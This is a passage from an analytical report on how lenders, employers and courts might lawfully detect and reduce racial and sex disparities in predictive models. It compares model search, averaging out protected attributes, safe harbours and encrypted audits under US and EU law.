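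Laufer and colleagues argue that a proposed alternative should be judged by how well it is likely to work for future applicants. A lender can check this by testing the model on data kept out of the search. They also prove that finding a fairer model that performs at least as well is computationally intractable in general. But in practice, randomly generating models sometimes reduced disparities on new data without reducing performance.

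### Is repeated selection different from training on race?

Choosing between two finished models is clearly different from training one with a fairness penalty, because both models would have existed even if nobody had known any applicant's race. The difference is less obvious when a lender chooses among thousands of candidate models, since it is then using race to search for a particular result.

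The methods differ in how much information about applicants' race can reach the final model. A choice between two models conveys at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Choosing the best of 1,024 models conveys at most 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Training with a penalty can convey far more, because it can use every borrower's race at each step. By this measure, even a large search is quite different from training on race if the lender generates all the candidates before it looks at any disparities.

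The difference shrinks when the results of one round guide the next. An engineer at one firm told Black and colleagues that the firm used demographic data as a "reward" while it varied features and settings. If a lender chose among 1,024 new models in each of 100 rounds, up to 1,000 bits of demographic information could reach the final model. The number of rounds matters more than the number of candidates. Such a search is close to slow training with a fairness penalty. If the lender allowed irrelevant features into the search, it could also find the kind of proxy that Lipton and colleagues observed, such as hair length.

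The legal difference between selection and penalised training may be smaller than lenders assume. Both yield a model that produces the same result for two people with the same file, and a lender may use either to reduce a racial disparity. A court would accept both methods if it objected only to unequal treatment of identical files, and reject both if it objected to any racial purpose. Selection has an advantage if the court agrees with Kim that no applicant has a right to a particular model, because the lender can then show that it might have adopted any of the candidates for ordinary business reasons. That is harder to show after many rounds of feedback, since the final model might never have existed without the data on race.

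### When someone outside the company needs to find the alternative

A person who sues over disparate impact may have to prove that a fairer model was available, usually without access to the company's data or computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show, without building one, that such a model probably exists.

The claimant trains small models with fairness penalties of different strengths and plots each one's prediction error against its gap in selection rates. The best results form a curve, called the Pareto frontier, along which reducing the gap increases the error. The claimant then uses a formula to predict where the curve would lie for a model as large as the company's. If the company's model has a much wider gap than the predicted curve shows at the same error, the company could probably have found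 a fairer model.

The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of how large the company's model and training set are, but not the model itself. Cen and colleagues say a claimant could train as few as seven small models, because the formula has seven unknown constants. Their own test on 10,000 artificial records used far more, with three runs at each of 100 penalty strengths. The predicted curves fitted the results well, but more than one set of constants gave a good fit. The method therefore still needs testing on real decisions.

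A lender could also object that it may not lawfully use the fairer model, because the theory allows models to receive the protected attribute as an input and the procedure trains them with a fairness penalty. The claimant would then have to show that a model that does not receive the attribute could achieve a similar result, and preferably that ordinary training could produce such a model without the penalty.

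## Proposals for lawful use of protected attributes

Most American lenders limit their legal risk by keeping data on race and sex away from the people who build their models, though this restricts what bias they can fix. Scholars and legislators have proposed alternatives. Some proposals would change the algorithm, some would give developers a stronger legal justification for using protected attributes, and others would change who holds the data or what happens to a company that examines it.

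### Averaging out the attribute

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep useful features without letting them act as proxies for protected attributes. They tried it on data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the method to bail decisions and defended its legality.

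The developer trains the model with the protected attribute as an input. When the model scores people, the developer enters the population average for everyone instead of each person's own value. In a simple regression, the estimate is

b₀ + b₁x + b₂z̄

where x is a permitted feature, z̄ is the average of the protected attribute, and the weights come from a model that received both. If the developer had left the attribute out of training, the weight on x would have been b₁ + b₂a, where a is the average change in the attribute when x rises by one. The extra b₂a is the proxy effect.

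Suppose two groups of borrowers, A and B, have 100 members each. Default depends only on the group, and the rate is 10% in A and 20% in B. Suppose also that 20 members of A and 80 of B share a neutral trait, such as owning a certain brand of phone. Among the 100 people with the phone, 2 from A and 16 from B default, so a blind model predicts a default rate of 18%. Among the 100 without it, 8 from A and 4 from B default, so the model predicts 12%.

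The phone has nothing to do with repayment, yet a member of A who owns one gets an estimate of 18% instead of 10%. A model that also receives group membership gives the phone no weight and predicts 10% for members of A and 20% for members of B. Half of the 200 borrowers belong to B, so the averaged model predicts 15% for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 10% | 20% |
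| Average estimate, blind model | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| Average estimate, averaged model | 15% | 15% |

Averaging removes the proxy effect, but it also discards the real difference in risk between the groups. The blind model's estimates are wrong by 3.2 points on average and the averaged model's by 5 points. This harms members of A, who could be women, because averaging raises their average estimate further above their true risk. A lender with a 12% limit would accept 80 members of A and 20 of B under the blind model but nobody under the averaged one, just as the blind lender rejected all 200 applicants with identical files.

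Yang and Dobbie accept this drawback. They call a disparity unwarranted if it comes from group membership, whether directly or through a proxy, even when group membership predicts the outcome. Disparities that come from other features remain. In their invented example, 80% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have a criminal record, and the model predicts who will miss a court date. Averaging narrows the gap in predicted risk from 35 to 27 points. The rest of the gap reflects the difference in records, so if biased policing produced some of those records, the averaged model keeps that bias.

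### How much averaging changed in New York

Yang and Dobbie tested the method on 264,379 men whom New York City judges had released before trial between 2008 and 2013. About 76% of them were Black. The table shows what would happen if a model chose half of the men for release.

| Model | Black share of those released | Share who would miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Receives race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Blind | 69.5% | 8.38% |
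| Averaged | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

In a rough estimate for the whole city, the averaged model would release about 3,500 more Black defendants than the blind one, with only 76 more missed court dates. The total number of releases stays the same, so about 3,500 fewer white defendants would be released. At a release rate of 90%, the two models differ by only 0.05 points. None of the models predicted well who would return to court, since the inputs explained less than 5% of the variation.

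For the model in the last row, Yang and Dobbie calculated the weights from white defendants' records alone and then applied them to everyone. They suggest this for cases where biased policing distorts the link between Black defendants' records and their behaviour. The method corrects the weights but not the records, so a Black defendant's unjustified conviction still enters the model. At a release rate of 70%, this model released a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than the blind model.

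### Would a court accept averaging?

Yang and Dobbie argue that averaging should not trigger strict scrutiny, because two people who differ only in race always get the same estimate and the developer uses race in training to keep it from affecting the result. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz also list models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables among their remedies for proxy discrimination. But they write, in a passage that Yang and Dobbie quote and dispute, that the process itself "explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination.

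Yang and Dobbie's argument draws partly on older voting cases in which the Supreme Court tolerated some awareness of race, so public bodies have had less reason to rely on it since *Callais*. A private employer using an averaged model is in a better position, because the model treats identical files identically and is not built to produce any particular balance between groups. The constrained model in Lipton and colleagues' simulation favoured long hair, but an averaged model would not have, because hair length did not predict whom employers had hired.

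In the EU, an averaged model avoids the problem in *Test-Achats* because nobody's price or score depends on their own sex. If the attribute is ethnic origin, the developer must still meet the conditions of Article 4a to train the model.

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang doubt that the best way to use race is to remove its effect. Suppose elective computer science courses predict job performance well for most students but hardly at all for minority students, many of whom avoided the courses because they felt unwelcome. A model that gives the courses the same weight for everyone will underrate strong minority candidates who took few of them. To correct this, the model would need to use each candidate's race when scoring them. Yang and Dobbie agree that such a model would be more accurate, but they consider it legally riskier than averaging.

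The legal scholar Talia Gillis objects that averaging fails in machine learning. In Gillis's test, the algorithm gave race a weight on some samples of the training data and ignored it on others, so the correction depended on chance. Yang and Dobbie reply that developers can remove the effect of race from each feature before training. But a flexible model would then need the attribute at the decision stage too. If men average 11 years of experience and women 5, a man and a woman who both have 8 years would enter the model as −3 and +3. The employer would have to know each applicant's sex and would treat identical files differently.

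A developer can avoid this by running the trained model on each applicant once for every possible value of the attribute and averaging the results. That works for any type of model, but it does not solve Gillis's problem, because if the model ignores race, other features can still stand in for it.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) suggests a simpler approach, in which lawmakers could gradually set caps on a variable's proxy power as courts and developers learn more. A cap requires protected attributes only for measurement, so it carries little legal risk. It would have to cover combinations of variables as well as single ones, or a model could recover the same information from several variables that are each under the cap.

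### Tying the correction to past discrimination

Ho and Xiang keep the race-aware methods and find a better justification for them in government contracting cases, where courts have allowed explicit racial preferences under certain conditions.

A city that wants to favour minority-owned firms usually begins with a disparity study, which compares those firms' share of the qualified firms in the market with their share of the city's contracts, often using a regression to rule out other explanations. If the study gives a strong basis in evidence that discrimination caused the gap, and the city played a part in that discrimination, the city may adjust bids so that a minority-owned firm can win at a slightly higher price. Courts allow numerical adjustments in these contracting cases, unlike in the university cases, and any algorithm needs such adjustments.

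The evidence also determines the size of the correction. In the earlier hiring records, an independent review found that past managers were responsible for 10 points of a 30-point gap. If the two groups were Black and white applicants to a public agency, Ho and Xiang's approach would support correcting only those 10 points. Developers otherwise have little guidance on how large a correction should be.

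Knowing why groups differ can even reverse the choice of correction. Wisconsin uses separate risk scores for women because they are reconvicted less often than men. Ho and Xiang point out that if courts have been more lenient towards women than towards men for the same conduct, a separate score builds in that leniency, and a single score might correct it.

### Does the justification survive the Harvard decision?

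The Harvard decision rejected diversity as a justification, and Ho and Xiang had already argued that diversity was a poor basis for algorithms. Remedying past discrimination remained a valid justification after both that decision and *Callais*, but only where the discrimination "violated the Constitution or a statute", according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court’s Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*.

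That condition rules out some of what Ho and Xiang suggested. They wrote that if a university's preference for the children of former students had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, that might justify giving those applicants 20 points. Such preferences may be unfair, but they were not in themselves illegal. Contracting programmes also face new legal limits. In July 2023, three weeks after the Harvard decision, a federal court in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups qualify as disadvantaged for its contracting programme.

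An agency might instead argue that it needs the correction to comply with Title VII, by analogy with the Voting Rights Act in *Callais*. But FindLaw notes that the Voting Rights Act justifies using race only when "properly construed", so the analogy helps the agency only if courts read Title VII broadly.

### Who could prove such a record?

A police department or school district that has already lost a discrimination case is in the best position to justify using protected attributes, because a court has identified the violation. Most other bodies would struggle. In *Bakke*, the medical school was too young to have a history of discrimination. The Defense Department lost a case over its bidding preferences because its disparity studies were not robust enough. Even a proven history may not be enough. The Supreme Court did not let Jefferson County's school district rely on its past segregation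 once a court had declared that the district had dealt with it.

An agency that buys a model faces a further problem, because any bias may come from the seller's hiring data rather than from anything the agency did. Ho and Xiang answer that in *Croson*, a 1989 contracting case, the Court allowed a public body to act if it had been a "passive participant" in private discrimination. The agency would still have to identify that discrimination precisely, using data that belong to the seller.

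Ho and Xiang acknowledge that their approach leaves many disparities uncorrected because nobody can trace them to the organisation using the model. They still see an advantage in encouraging organisations to study their own bias. This effect is doubtful if nobody has sued yet, because a study that proves unlawful discrimination justifies the correction but also gives the victims evidence for a lawsuit. Organisations therefore have a reason to avoid such studies unless the law protects them.

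EU law is more permissive on this point. An employer that corrects false records probably prevents discrimination regardless of who caused the error, so it doesn't have to prove that it was at fault.

### Protecting companies that test themselves

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already lets lenders keep the results of voluntary self-tests out of court if they take steps to correct the likely violations they find. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as customers, but generally not statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how lenders audit their models.

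Congress could extend the legal privilege for lenders' self-tests to model audits. This would remove one reason for lenders to avoid testing their models for bias, but it would also hide evidence from the people a model has harmed. One solution is to protect the company's analysis but not the underlying decisions, so that claimants can run their own tests. The law professors Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026) give a reason to think this could work. They argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than people, because an outsider can rerun an algorithm under controlled conditions and measure its bias. Fagan similarly thinks that claimants are best placed to propose fairer alternatives, if they have access to testing data.

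Recent bills in Congress would require disclosure instead:

- **The AI Civil Rights Act of 2025.** Before releasing a system, a company would have to check whether it could plausibly cause harm and, if so, hire an independent auditor. MeriTalk reports that companies using such systems would also need annual checks, with a further audit covering disparate impacts if they found harm. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 6356*, the results would go to the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days, and companies would keep records for at least ten years.
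- **The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025.** This would require impact assessments and tests of how well a system performs for different groups, as congress.wiki (2025) summarises it.

Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. A duty to report, unlike a privilege, forces reluctant companies to look for bias. But it does not specify how a company may lawfully fix any bias it finds, and the report may lead to a lawsuit.

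### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, which gives companies a reason to meet them. In 2019 the US housing department proposed one for algorithms that did not use protected attributes or close substitutes for them. This would have encouraged companies to leave those inputs out, even where a combination of weaker proxies produced a large disparity.

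ALEC's *Technology‑Neutral Anti‑Discrimination Clarification Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would apply existing discrimination law to decisions made with AI, but developers would be liable only if they intentionally discriminated or knowingly assisted someone else who did. This would protect developers from liability for uses they could not foresee. It may also discourage them from testing for disparities, because a developer that has measured a disparity can no longer claim to be unaware of it.

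A safe harbour for documented searches for fairer models would avoid that problem. To qualify, a company would have to build several models, compare their results by group on fresh data, adopt the fairest one that met its needs and keep a record. Companies might want this protection under laws like a bill before the New York State Senate, which would treat a disparity as unjustified if an alternative could serve the company's legitimate interest with less effect on the group. A company that never searched cannot know whether such an alternative exists.

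Critics could reasonably fear that a company would gain immunity through a token search of three similar models. Lawmakers could respond by requiring a statistical stopping rule, like the one Hays and colleagues propose, and by protecting the company from damages but not from an order to change its model.

A state can exempt a company from claims under state law, but only Congress can protect it from a man who sues under Title VII because the company chose a model that helped women. The state exemption itself can also be challenged in court. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the complaint against Colorado, in which the Justice Department objected that the law "expressly authorizes intentional differential treatment" to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A safe harbour that protects testing and model selection for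 the benefit of any group, including men and white people, would be easier to defend.

Colorado's exclusion for self-testing is no longer a model, because the replacement bill dropped the term "algorithmic discrimination", which the exclusion qualified (News From The States, *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*). Other states may hesitate to try a similar exclusion. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal of July 2026 named Colorado's ban even though the state had already repealed it.

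### Letting someone else hold the data

A company could also have its model audited without learning anyone's race. A trusted third party, such as a university or a statistics office, would collect or already hold the data on race. The company would send the third party a list of applicants and their scores and receive only the selection rate for each racial group. In the United States, this would help the company show that nobody who decided on an application could have considered race.

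In the EU, the company could avoid Article 4a's ban on sharing sensitive data by sending only names and scores to a body that lawfully holds the ethnic data for its own purposes. The company would need an ordinary lawful basis for sending the names and scores, and the body would need legal authority to combine them with the ethnic data.

Regulators could play this role for a whole industry. Prince and Schwarcz suggest making firms collect and disclose data on protected groups, and American mortgage lenders already report such data. A government database of ethnic origin would tempt hackers and could help a future government persecute a minority. A regulator could reduce these risks by holding data on a random sample of people instead of everyone. Policy in the United States is moving away from such collection, since the employment commission has proposed to stop gathering employers' annual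 figures on race and sex.

### Auditing encrypted data

Encryption can reduce the need to trust anyone. In a method called secret sharing, each applicant's device splits their answer (1 for members of the group, 0 for everyone else) into two random-looking numbers. The last two digits of the numbers' sum give the answer. The company gets one number and the auditor gets the other, and neither can learn anything about the answer from its number alone.

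| Successful applicant | Answer | Company's number | Auditor's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total, without hundreds | | 24 | 78 |

The company and the auditor publish only their totals, 24 and 78, which add up to 102. Dropping the hundred leaves 2, so two of the three successful applicants belong to the group. They can do the same for rejected applicants and compare the selection rates. Real systems use much larger numbers, and a developer can use similar methods to train a model on encrypted attributes.

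The results can still reveal a person's group. If the company repeats the audit after adding one applicant and the total rises by one, it knows which group that applicant belongs to. Adding a little random noise to each result solves this but makes small disparities harder to detect. The method also depends on honest answers, and the people the model rejected may be the least willing to reply.

Encrypting protected attributes does not settle whether using them is lawful. EU authorities may well treat the numbers held by the company and the auditor as sensitive data, because the two could combine them. No court has decided whether an auditor who holds numbers that are meaningless on their own has "access" to the data under Article 4a. Encrypted training hides race from the developer, but the model still changes because of race, so a US court might require a legal justification.

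### The case for keeping strict blindness

Some people would rather keep protected attributes out of models altogether and accept the drawbacks. A good version of this position allows audits but forbids using race or sex to train or adjust a model. The Manhattan Institute's *Fight Bias and Legalize Meritocracy* takes a similar view of discrimination law in general. It recommends rigorous data analysis and audits to find and eliminate bias against Black Americans and other minorities, as well as equal protection for everyone, including white and Asian people.

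Supporters of blindness can accept that group averages are often accurate and still reject their use, as the Supreme Court has done for decades. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down Oklahoma's higher drinking age for young men, which the state had set because 2% of them had been arrested for drink-driving, compared with 0.18% of young women. It also refused to let a pension plan charge women more because they lived about five years longer on average, and wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" was not reason enough. By the same reasoning, a lender should not deny a careful man a loan because other men default.

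Giving models protected attributes also does not reliably help the people it is supposed to protect. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, a model that received race would have approved fewer Black borrowers and charged them more. The race-adjusted kidney equation delayed Black patients' transplants. Once the law allows race in models, companies will use it where it is profitable, and a rule allowing only beneficial uses would require judges to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. In the case about Jefferson County's schools, the Court also rejected Seattle's use of race as a tie-breaker to integrate its schools, and warned that history "should teach greater humility" about telling good racial classifications from bad ones.

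The Manhattan Institute warns that discrimination against overrepresented groups provokes resentment and lawsuits. Rejected applicants have less reason to suspect unfair treatment if they know that every file went through the same model, built without regard to race.

Many corrections are still possible under blindness. After an audit, a company can drop an unnecessary job requirement, correct false records or choose a better outcome to predict, as the researchers did with the health model that had used past costs. A clinic can measure sitting height instead of asking about race. In the New York data, averaging raised the Black share of those released by less than one percentage point, which suggests that blindness can do little harm.

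That estimate does not apply to every field, since the lung equations lost much more accuracy for Black people in Britain. Blindness also does not treat everyone as an individual. The lender with 200 identical files still judges each woman by an average that includes the men. A supporter can answer that using an average over all applicants at least does not sort them by sex. That is a coherent moral position, but it means that creditworthy women are denied loans.

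A stricter version would also ban audits. It protects privacy better but is harder to defend, because without the data nobody can tell how much harm blindness causes or who is harmed.

### The proposals side by side

The risks in the table are estimates, since courts have tested few of these proposals on an actual model.

| Proposal | Stage of use | Legal risk in the US | Legal risk in the EU | Remaining bias |
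|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged model | Training | Uncertain, and higher for public bodies | Fairly low for sex; Article 4a's conditions apply to ethnic origin | Ignores real differences between groups and keeps errors in the records |
| Caps on proxies | Measurement | Low | Low, with the same conditions on data | Combinations of features that each pass |
| Correction tied to past discrimination | Training or decision | High without proof of a specific violation | Fairly low for correcting proven errors, high for group thresholds | Discrimination that nobody can trace to the organisation |
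| Protected self-testing | Collection and measurement | Low | Low if the company meets the conditions on data | Everything the company finds but does not fix |
| Safe harbour for documented searches | Choice among finished models | Fairly low for companies, uncertain for public bodies | Fairly low, though EU law offers no such immunity | The gap in the fairest model found |
| Third-party audit | Collection and measurement | Low | Unclear for ethnic origin because of the ban on sharing | Everything the company does not fix, plus errors from missing answers |
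| Encrypted audit | Collection and measurement | Low | Unclear for the same reason | The same, and small gaps that the noise hides |
| Strict blindness with audits | Measurement | Low for disparate treatment, but disparate impact claims remain | Moderate, because a proxy can be direct discrimination | Proxy effects and wrong estimates for whole groups |
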